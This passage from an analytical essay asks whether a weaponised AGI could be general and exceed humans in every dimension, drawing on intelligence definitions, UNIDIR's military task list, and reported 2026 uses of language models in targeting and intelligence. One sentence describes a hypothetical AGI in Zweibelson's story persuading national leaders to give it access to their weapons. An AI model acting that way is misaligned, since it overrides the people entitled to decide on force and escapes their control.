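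The measure is of little direct use to an army. No program can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that simulates an environment, for every environment, so testers can only approximate the score. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an awkward choice can put almost any agent near the top or the bottom. A realistic war would take a very long program to simulate and would therefore carry so little weight that success in it would add almost nothing to the total.

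*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, later took a more practical approach, comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or a little better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one at least the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" at least the 99th, while a "superhuman" one beats everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, was a narrow virtuoso. To reach a general level, a system must perform at that standard across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

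In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "emerging", their lowest general level, because it wrote short essays competently but did most other things less well. Models have improved greatly since then, so the rating is mainly of historical interest. Their separate scale for autonomy has dated less. It runs from a tool, through a consultant and a collaborator, to an agent that acts by itself. A very capable system can remain a consultant if its owners want it to, and the lower-left cell of the table above shows this case.

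The weakness of the levels is that they have no fixed list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, fills that gap with a scoring scheme. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and its categories come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities on which many intelligence tests are based. The scheme covers ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and a score of 100 per cent would mean AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on this scale.

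| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is a lower bound for later models. Its zero for storing memories matters more than its total score. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could reach 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. If it served as a staff officer, it would know a great deal about warfare but start each day with no memory of the current war.

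Engineers work around the problem by giving a model a searchable archive or a very long text to reread, which the paper calls a "capability contortion" because it hides the missing ability. This might not matter to an army, since human staffs also depend on logs and handover notes, and a model that reads ten thousand pages of them in a minute may do the job well enough. The scheme also has no specifically military tests and leaves out physical skill, so a high score would be better evidence of an ability to plan or to invent weapons than of an ability to control them.

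### Eighteen military tasks and a nineteenth

The range of tasks that armies carry out shows more concretely how broad such a system's abilities would have to be. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists 18 tasks that come before anyone selects and attacks a target.

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Command and control | 1. Analyse targets; 2. choose weapons; 3. assess the weapons' effects; 4. estimate harm to civilians and other risks; 5. write the mission plan; 6. plan for contingencies; 7. adapt manoeuvres during the battle; 8. assess the campaign's impact, including on public opinion |
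| Information management | 9. Clean and combine surveillance data; 10. analyse the data; 11. analyse own, friendly and enemy capabilities; 12. analyse terrain, infrastructure and effects on civilians; 13. summarise the findings; 14. pass information along the chain of command; 15. keep information and communications secure |
| Logistics | 16. Organise equipment, transport and personnel; 17. monitor the condition of people and equipment |
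| Training | 18. Run training and simulations |

A single system that covered the whole list would need to handle very different material. Task 3 involves the physics of how a shell breaks into fragments. Task 8 requires judging the mood of a foreign public from its news and social media, and task 17 might require noticing a crack in a propeller blade. The time available also varies, since task 7 may allow seconds for an answer and task 16 can take months.

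A general military system would also have to carry conclusions from one task to another. If terrain analysis shows that a bridge cannot bear tanks, the mission plan, contingency plans and transport schedule all have to change. Grand-Clément warns that a fragmented system, whose parts cannot exchange data, would hamper the use of AI.

An army could nevertheless cover Grand-Clément's list by buying eighteen narrow programs and connecting them, but the combined system would still be confined to set tasks. Grand-Clément does not present the list as complete, and it leaves out payroll, medical care and the attack itself. To count as general, a system would have to handle tasks that nobody had listed.

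Suppose an army captures a town and detains the local police, and the mayor offers to restart the waterworks if the army frees them. None of the eighteen programs has negotiation as its task. A general system would first have to recognise that the offer needs an answer and work out what a good outcome would be. It would have to find out what it did not know, such as whether the police had fired on anyone, how long the town could last without water and what the law of occupation requires. Then it would draft terms, get approval from whoever could authorise the release, and check a week later that the water was running. It should also connect the deal to its other work, because the army's troops may be drinking the same water.

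A current language model would make a respectable attempt at the terms, although nobody built it to negotiate with mayors. This is the main reason to treat general-purpose models differently from the weapons in the previous section. A single good answer proves little, since the model's training data may include many similar cases. A fair test would draw dozens of unlisted problems from the diaries of working officers, keep them secret until the test, and compare the model's results with those of people who faced the same problems with the same information.

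### General-purpose models in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that includes a language model, is the closest thing to a general military system in use. The United States relied on it in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days.

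The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reports that the language model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon was using even as it severed ties with the company. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which summarises reporting by the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*, Maven drew on satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. It suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

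This covers perhaps half of UNIDIR's list, mostly in target analysis, choice of weapons and the handling of intelligence. The legal assessment shows how fast the field has moved. In 2023 the experts Grand-Clément consulted said AI might give rapid first opinions on legal questions by 2035, but noted that the reasoning might be extremely hard to computerise. Less than three years later, newspapers were describing a version of this capability in combat, although they did not report how good the legal opinions were.

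Part of this breadth comes from the platform as a whole rather than from any one model in it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A platform that absorbs ten narrow programs may still be no more able than they were to bargain with a mayor, which Claude could attempt. But press accounts mostly credit "the system" with the suggestions and rankings, so it is hard to tell how much of the targeting work the language model did and how much was done by older software for recognising images and sorting data.

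The armed forces also used Maven for a much narrower purpose than its model would allow. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that commanders mainly use such systems to produce as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not assess whether more strikes bring success. Other former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did its tasks as programmed. A general-purpose model can thus be limited to set tasks, because its users decide how much of its generality to use.

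Maven recommended targets and officers approved them, so people kept the formal power to decide. It is less clear how much thought went into each approval. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not measure how long anyone looked at a given file, because many officers work in parallel and planners had probably studied some of the targets for years.

The worst known error of the campaign shows how hard it is to tell how far a decision was made by a person and how far by software. On the first day, an American strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while the Arms Control Association puts the toll above 170, most of them pupils. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Three US senators have cited reports that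 the targeting software relied on outdated geographical data, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but as of late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's part in the strike remained unresolved. If old map data was the cause, greater generality might have helped only if the system had checked the map's age.

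Less is known about China. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the Chinese armed forces were probably already using language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence work. Its evidence was partly a defence contractor's claim to have supplied one. That claim does not prove that the models are in use, but it is public information, so experts interviewed in March for Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) went too far when they said that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military at all.

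### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Ten days later, Biddle (2026) described it in The Intercept as a more realistic danger than rogue superintelligence, in an article titled *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*.

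Biddle identifies the chatbot involved as a large language model, but nobody has publicly said which one. According to *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026), CNN could not determine whether it was a commercial or a government product. A former senior official said that the military's internal tools mostly copy commercial ones with minimal changes. The incident is therefore evidence about general-purpose models as a class, not about Maven or any particular company's model.

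An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked the chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out without checking it. According to CNN extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false", though CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

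The chatbot had no weapon and no authority, so the case belongs in the lower-left cell of the table. People requested the analysis, passed it on, ordered the operation and stopped it. The chatbot's breadth of ability still made the mistake more dangerous. A narrow program for searching manifests might have returned a wrong entry, but it could not have merged that entry with intercepts or written it up in the form that officers trust. AI did the research, the inference and the drafting, which might otherwise have been divided among several people, each with a chance to notice the mistake.

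The case does not show that such models are incompetent at intelligence work in general, because an error rate cannot be estimated from one error without a count of the correct reports. But Torres's sources say that such fabrications have not been isolated incidents, and that younger analysts tend to rely on the tools uncritically.

### A language model in command of a drone swarm

Researchers at Fudan University note that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes projects called "Swarm Forge" and "Agent Network". A system that combined the two ideas would be hard to classify. An officer might tell a language model to keep a road open until dawn. The model would split the aim into tasks, send some drones to watch the approaches and others to attack vehicles that threaten the road, and revise their orders as reports came in, though each drone would be as narrow as before.

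The combination of model and drones is general as a commander but narrow as a weapons controller. When planning, it has the breadth of the model and can consider the weather, the law and the enemy's probable aims. It can act only through the drones, which can fly, observe and explode. If the best way to keep the road open is to pay a local militia to leave, the model may recommend that, but the drones cannot carry it out.

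Its autonomy depends on whether the software requires an officer to approve every order. If it does, the model is an adviser that also drafts orders quickly. If the orders go straight to the drones, the system moves into the lower-right cell, even though neither the model nor the drones have become more intelligent. Under the American definition, they form an autonomous weapon system once the model starts to select targets.

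Such a swarm could handle some cases that the simpler weapons could not. For example, a model that can interpret video might recognise a white flag and call off the attack. But if the enemy jams the radio link, the drones go back to their fixed instructions, so the swarm might lose its generality within minutes of a battle starting. A model small enough to run on board would avoid this problem, but smaller models are usually less capable.

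### Many narrow services instead of one general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler has questioned whether generality requires a general machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power. Some of these services develop new ones. If they do this well enough, the collection can eventually do anything a general agent could, including tasks nobody foresaw, although no single service has broad abilities or long-term aims of its own.

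To respond to the mayor's offer, an army equipped in this way would ask its development service for a negotiating program. The service might train one on past negotiations, test it and connect it to the services that cover water and law, bringing the number of programs from eighteen to nineteen. If generality means breadth of competent work, the whole collection is general, just as an army is general although its cooks cannot fly aircraft.

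How general a set of services is in practice depends on how quickly it can add a new one, and deadlines in war can be very short. The engineers who changed the X-62A's software between flights were also adding abilities on request, but they needed days or weeks to do it. A system that takes a month to add a service for negotiating can't help a town that will run out of water within days.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made a related objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report appeared. Branwen argued that systems that choose their own actions, including what to look up and what to learn next, should outperform systems that wait for people to connect the pieces, so competition will favour agents. The argument is especially strong in war, where the slower side may lose while its people are still connecting the pieces. Drexler's defenders can answer that machines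 may connect the pieces too, and that bounded parts are easier to test and replace. But automating the connections brings back some of what Drexler's model was meant to avoid, because a service that coordinates all the others towards one aim begins to resemble a general agent with many tools.

Large language models fit neither picture neatly. Drexler's services have narrow abilities and narrow jobs, while Claude has broad abilities but can still work as a service, receiving one request and returning one answer. Maven mixes the two, with a general-purpose model working alongside specialised programs under officers who set the aim. A more capable version could cover most military tasks without any part having the goal of running a war or the ability to do so. It would count as an AGI if assessed as one system, and an army could use it as a weapon. The risk of disobedience would then lie mainly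 in whatever coordinated the services, which for now is usually a person.

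## What it means to exceed humans in every dimension

The claim that a weaponised AGI would greatly exceed people in every dimension is much stronger than the claim that it would be general. A general system could handle every task in a war and still do most of them worse than a good officer. How much stronger the claim is depends on which people the system must exceed, by how much and at what.

The usual definitions of superintelligence require it to exceed humans in nearly every field, rather than in every one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from scientific invention to dealing with other people. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025)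 describes AI that is vastly better than humans at "nearly all cognitive tasks".

"Practically", "virtually" and "nearly" all allow exceptions. A machine that was poor at judging wine could be superintelligent under Bostrom's definitions without exceeding people in every dimension. Zweibelson allowed no exceptions in 2023, requiring a general AI to equal or exceed people at any task in any domain. The 2026 article uses the phrase "all relevant or useful domains".

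### Better than whom

Outperforming the average person is a low bar. Most adults have never planned an air campaign, so a system that plans one better than they would may still be useless to an air force.

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence uses the best human expert in each field as the standard. Nobody is the best at everything, so the system would have to beat one person at codebreaking, another at logistics and another at negotiation. The "superhuman" level in Google DeepMind's scheme uses a similar standard.

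Armies plan wars with a general staff, whose several hundred officers can work on fuel, weather and targets at the same time and catch one another's mistakes. This makes the staff harder to outperform than any single officer, so a system could surpass every officer individually and still plan worse than the staff as a whole.

A general staff, however, is not a superintelligence. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* adds that a company can design every part of a smartphone but could never program an operating system in one minute, however many people it hired. A general staff likewise does well at work it can divide among its members and is slow at everything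 else.

Zweibelson sets the highest standard in a scenario for 2030, in which an AI system seems smarter than all human experts combined. But an army's advantage depends on how its system compares with the enemy's staff and software. A system that could beat any unaided staff might have only a small advantage over a staff using last year's AI model.

### Greatly, by what measure

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure, because tasks can be timed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, puts the components of a digital mind at ten million times the speed of neurons. But a computer may need far more steps than a brain to reach the same thought, so the mind itself would not necessarily be ten million times faster.

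Cost is also measurable, but it can be misleading. *Superintelligence Reading Group* distinguishes a machine that works as well as a human regardless of cost from one that does so for what a human would cost. It also mentions a machine that replaces people because it is cheap, though its work is often worse. An intelligence agency might prefer a translation program that makes more mistakes than its best linguist if the program can translate every intercepted call instead of one in a thousand. Whether the program "exceeds" the linguist depends on whether we measure the number of calls translated or the accuracy of the translations.

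Quality has no natural unit, so calling one campaign plan twice as good as another has no clear meaning. If two planners played a hundred wargames against each other, the number of wins would show which was better, but not always by how much, because a planner that won every game might be slightly or vastly better than its opponent.

### Every dimension of what

Most definitions cover only cognition, which leaves out much of what soldiers do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do poorly at things people find easy, such as walking, and well at things people find hard, such as chess. They also mention a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A military version might require a machine to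 replace a broken tank track in the mud.

People who expect AGI soon reply, in Zweibelson's account, that it would quickly advance robotics and so be able to act in the physical world. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what the system would invent. When first switched on, the system might be better than people at designing a robot mechanic but still unable to fix a tank.

Judgement includes both forecasting and weighing one good against another. A tester can compare an officer's forecasts, such as that the enemy will retreat if a bridge falls, with a machine's. The officer may also have to decide whether the bridge is worth fifty lives. A machine might make such decisions more consistently than people or with better information, but no test could prove that its answers were better, because people disagree about what the right answers are.

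A machine could not gain the authority to decide on war just by becoming more intelligent, because that authority is not an ability. The US Constitution, for example, gives Congress the power to declare war whether or not its members understand strategy, and a historian who knows more about war than all of them cannot declare one.

So no machine could literally exceed people in every dimension through intelligence alone. A defender can answer that the list should include only abilities, and that a lack of authority would hardly restrain a system that was very good at persuading those who had it. The American AGI in Zweibelson's story relies on persuasion when it presses the country's leaders for access to their weapons. Governments can also delegate some decisions to a machine. But a machine that tricked a government into war would have power without legitimacy, as would a general who did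 the same.

### Dominance and averages

With authority removed, the claim concerns a list of *n* abilities. Let aᵢ be the system's score on ability *i*, and hᵢ the score of the people it is up against. There are two ways to be ahead:

- **Average superiority:** w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ > w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ, where the weights w are positive, add up to 1 and reflect how much each ability matters.
- **Dominance:** aᵢ > hᵢ for every *i*. To exceed people *greatly*, the system must also be ahead by some wide margin each time.

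The table shows invented scores for a system that is superior on average but does not dominate.

| Ability | System | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence | 95 | 60 |
| Planning supply | 90 | 60 |
| Designing weapons | 95 | 55 |
| Predicting the enemy's moves | 80 | 65 |
| Keeping an ally in the war | 40 | 70 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **80** | **62** |

The system's lead depends on the weights. If the ally gets 70 per cent of the weight and the other abilities get 7.5 per cent each, the staff wins by 67 to 55. A dominant system would stay ahead whatever the weights. The strong claim is attractive because a general who owned such a system would not need to know in advance which abilities a war would test.

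A single exception would refute the claim that a system exceeds humans in every dimension. Suppose a system has a 95 per cent chance of beating a human staff at each of the 18 military tasks on UNIDIR's list. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 40 per cent chance of winning at all 18 (0.95¹⁸). A system that is strong at one task is usually strong at others, so the true figure would probably be higher, but adding tasks can only lower it. Nobody could fully verify the claim, because "every dimension" covers an endless list of tasks.

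Dominance is rare even between machines from very different periods. An F-16 flies far faster and higher than a Sopwith Camel, a British fighter of the First World War, and carries much heavier weapons. But the Camel can turn in a smaller circle and take off from a meadow, so the F-16 does not dominate it, even though pilots would choose the F-16 for a fight.

### Three forms of superintelligence

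Bostrom's 2014 book describes three ways a mind could be superintelligent. The definitions below follow the quotations in Chen (2023), *From HLAI to Superintelligence*.

A **speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a computer emulation of a human brain. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than the original brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

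In war, such a mind would be useful for missile warning. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from one continent to another, and to an officer thinking 10,000 times faster, that half hour would feel like seven months. The officer could reconsider every option many times, but the missile, the interceptors and the president would all seem almost motionless. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's own image of a falling teacup that seems to take several hours to reach the carpet. (From a height of one metre, it would be about 75 minutes.)

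A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any present system. It does best at problems that divide into parts its members can solve in parallel and check separately. Thousands of copies of an ordinary analyst could each watch one enemy port or airfield day and night. They would be less help in inventing a bold deception, because all its parts have to fit a single idea. Similarly, according to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, although Einstein succeeded.

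A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The usual analogy is the gap between people and other animals. A troop of chimpanzees would never plan a siege, no matter how large it was or how long it had. A military system of this kind might find a flaw in an enemy's codes that no team of human mathematicians ever would.

Zweibelson's ten thousand digital strategists would work collectively and fast. Their thinking would also be better in quality than that of humans only if they produced ideas about war that human strategists could not. Zweibelson expects them to produce "undiscovered war concepts", but neither their number nor their speed guarantees this.

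None of these forms guarantees dominance. A mediocre officer sped up 10,000 times would still write mediocre plans, though it could write hundreds of them and keep the best. *Superintelligence 5* explains that the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks that each does well itself, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. Creating them may take too long to matter in a six-week war.

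The three forms also make it easy to shift from one meaning of "smarter" to another. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls this the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument, because he says little in his book about what intelligence is and relies on three different conceptions of it. Fast chips, for example, are good evidence that a machine could think quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could have ideas no human would have.

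### Why one slow step matters

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job saves less time than one might expect, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. The principle is now known as Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part of the job that the improvement affects, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

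Suppose planning an operation takes 100 hours. The staff spend 90 of them collecting information, drafting plans and checking routes, and the commanders spend the other 10 discussing and approving the result. If an AI system takes over the staff work and the commanders go on as before, planning still takes at least 10 hours, so making the system faster soon brings little further gain.

| Speed-up of the staff work | Total time | Overall gain |
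|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.09 hours | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | 10 hours | 10 times |

Increasing the speedup from 100 times to 1,000 times saves only 49 minutes, less than the commanders would save by ending their discussion an hour early. The step at which the system is no faster than people limits the speed of the whole process, so exceeding humans in almost every dimension can be much less valuable than exceeding them in all of them.

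The army can, however, shorten or remove the slow step, which is the commanders' part. If they cut it to one hour, the cycle takes 1.9 hours and runs about 53 times faster than at first. If they remove it, the cycle runs 111 times faster. Commanders can also do their thinking in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can respond at once because the company has already spent months on its procedures. Commanders could similarly agree beforehand which targets the system may attack, much as a ship's crew sets up the Phalanx.

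Competition would push armies in this direction. Zweibelson quotes the analysts Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, who argue that once one side uses AI to speed up its decisions, the other comes under pressure to do the same.

The reply works less well for physical steps, since planning a voyage in an hour doesn't make a ship full of tanks cross the ocean any faster. Removing the human step can also remove a useful check. In the case of the Chinese ship, American forces called off the boarding only because officials took a closer look at the report. Quality could improve as well as speed, however, since a plan that still took 10.9 hours might be much better than the one people would have written in 100.

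### Is intelligence a single scale?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly thinks people are wrong to picture intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and AI about to climb past, because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it is poor at most other kinds of thinking. Kelly accepts that AI will exceed people in many dimensions, but not that "one entity will do all we do better".

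Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* gives a counterexample from baseball. Running, throwing and hitting are different skills, yet every centre fielder in the major leagues is better than the post's author at all of them. Likewise, intelligence can have many dimensions and a machine can still be ahead of people in each. Kelly also doubts that intelligence can grow without limit, but a superintelligence would only need more intelligence than people have.

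The example shows that dominance is possible in principle, but the concept is easier to apply to baseball than to war. A reader commented under the post that we know which skills make a good centre fielder and can measure them objectively, but know much less about the components of intelligence. We also know much less about the components of generalship, and nobody can confirm that a machine exceeds humans in every relevant ability without a complete list of those abilities.

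Kelly also argues that design trade-offs prevent any machine from being best at everything, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* responds that many of the limits on human thought come from biology and need not apply to machines. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, while engineers can give a computer more memory without making it slower if someone pays for the chips and power.

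Trade-offs also limit what a designer can do with a fixed budget more than they limit how far one design can surpass another. The F-16's engineers had to balance speed, range and weapons load, yet their aircraft exceeds the Sopwith Camel in all three. Kelly's argument shows that a general system will often lose to a specialised machine built with the same resources, but not that it will lose to people.

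### The no-free-lunch argument

A more mathematical objection is based on the "no free lunch" theorems. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Critics of AGI often take this to mean that a general-purpose learner is impossible.

A small example shows why the theorems hold. Suppose a program that sorts radar contacts into friends and foes has seen three contacts, all friends, and must classify a fourth. The fourth contact is a friend in half of the logically possible worlds that fit those observations and a foe in the other half. If all these worlds are equally likely, the program's guess has a 50% chance of being right, however well the program is designed.

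Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also argue that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over unlimited tasks, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They conclude that AI should specialise, and that people seem to have general intelligence only because they cannot see their own blind spots.

LeCun had already argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and called brains "extremely general". Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures, means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that the theorem limits any finite system in practice.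 Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have neither kind of intelligence, because their limited time, memory and attention let them solve only a tiny share of possible problems.

The argument's main weakness is that its average gives equal weight to worlds in which radar contacts are friends or foes purely at random, and armies do not fight in such worlds. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the underlying assumption misguided and says it seems absurd in real situations. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some algorithms outperform others on average if simpler problems get more weight than complicated ones.

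Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for this simplicity in real data. A computer can compress data only if the data contain some pattern, and random data rarely do. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The real datasets in the paper were highly compressible. The researchers also rearranged tables, including data on airline delays and web page clicks, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks could still learn from them, although the tables had nothing to do with pictures.

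They conclude that real problems from different fields share enough structure for one learner to do well at many of them. This probably holds for much of war, where engines burn fuel at steady rates and roads flood in predictable places. However, an enemy has good reason to create unfamiliar problems.

The case for specialisation also weakens the claim of superhuman ability less than it seems to. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is weak compared with ordinary chess software. If people are narrow specialists who are bad at most things, they are easier to exceed. The paper proposes that AI should aim for a system that can learn to surpass people at anything important they do. This comes close to dominance, except that the system would acquire abilities as it needed them, so an army would need to know how long each one took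 to learn. A general system could also use specialised systems where they were more reliable, such as a Phalanx for shooting down missiles.

### Superiority where it counts

The strong claim is possible in principle, but very hard to confirm. To win a war, a country would need only a large lead in the few abilities that decided that war and adequate performance in the rest. Britain's codebreaking machines in the Second World War could only search for the settings of enemy cipher machines, but they were still extremely valuable.

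Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of single capabilities that might be enough. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, could bring what they call "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals but nuclear deterrence still works. Sensors that reveal every submarine in the ocean, or a defence that stops every missile, would threaten deterrence itself. A state that gained such a capability might achieve a "strategic monopoly" on power.

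Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, made a similar argument to a Senate committee in 2025. He warned that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives its owner a decisive military advantage (Washington Times, 2025). His example was exceptional skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences. A system with that skill might still be unable to do other things humans can do, such as comfort a prisoner or fix a tank.

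Princeton CITP expects machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, so there may never be a single day when AI becomes superhuman. A machine could gain a decisive lead in cyberattack years before it matched people at diplomacy, or without ever matching them. That lead might not even require an AGI, since a narrow system built for cyberattack could be enough. Generality would help more with inventing weapons that nobody has yet imagined, because people cannot build a narrow program for a task they cannot describe.

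The weaker claim requires someone to know which abilities will be decisive, which depends on the opponent. Dominance in every dimension would avoid this problem. Skill at cyberattack could cripple an industrial country that depends on its power grid, but it would do little against a militia that travels by motorcycle and sends its orders on paper. An enemy who learned where the system was weak would try to fight there, and could win if the weakness was serious enough.

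## Whether such a system can be built

The case for a supreme weapon starts from the premise that people can build an artificial general intelligence at all. The usual argument for this has four steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it produces general intelligence.
2. If one physical system can do this, engineers can in principle build another.
3. Nothing suggests that the brain is the best possible design, so a machine could surpass it.
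4. General-purpose models keep improving in many fields at once, which suggests that present methods are leading towards such a machine.

### Testing the argument

Few scientists doubt that the brain does our thinking. Anaesthetics stop thought, and a stroke can remove a single ability, such as speech. Someone who believes that thought needs an immaterial soul can reject the first step of the argument, but the argument is only about what a machine can do. A planning system would be useful to an army if its plans worked, whether or not it had an inner life.

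It is harder to show that engineers can do what nature has done. The sun shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, yet engineers have spent more than seventy years trying to build a practical fusion power station. Nobody fully understands how the brain works, so copying it might take even longer. But engineers may not have to copy it, just as they built aircraft without flapping wings.

The brain's biological limits and the strength of chess software both support the claim that the brain is not the best possible design. They show that performance above the human level is possible in some tasks, but not how much improvement is possible in others. For example, no forecaster can predict the weather in detail more than a few weeks ahead, because small measurement errors keep growing. Parts of war may be unpredictable in the same way.

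These three steps make AGI possible in principle but don't indicate when it might be built. Only the improvement of present models suggests that it might come soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, relies on that trend. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI writes that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. But progress could stall, or it could continue only in the abilities that developers know how to train, so the trend has to be checked separately for each ability.

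### Mathematics and forecasting

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof by working with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), it is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. In September, OpenAI had solved another of the most famous open problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

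*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), reports that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The fluid-flow problem took OpenAI's system 88 hours, according to Patel. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they have solved one of the hardest problems in the world without that ability.

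Both points matter for a machine that invents weapons. An army that can state its problem precisely, such as how to make armour lighter or find a flaw in an enemy's cipher, could gain a great deal from a system that only solves problems. It would gain less if the decisive invention were one nobody had thought to ask for.

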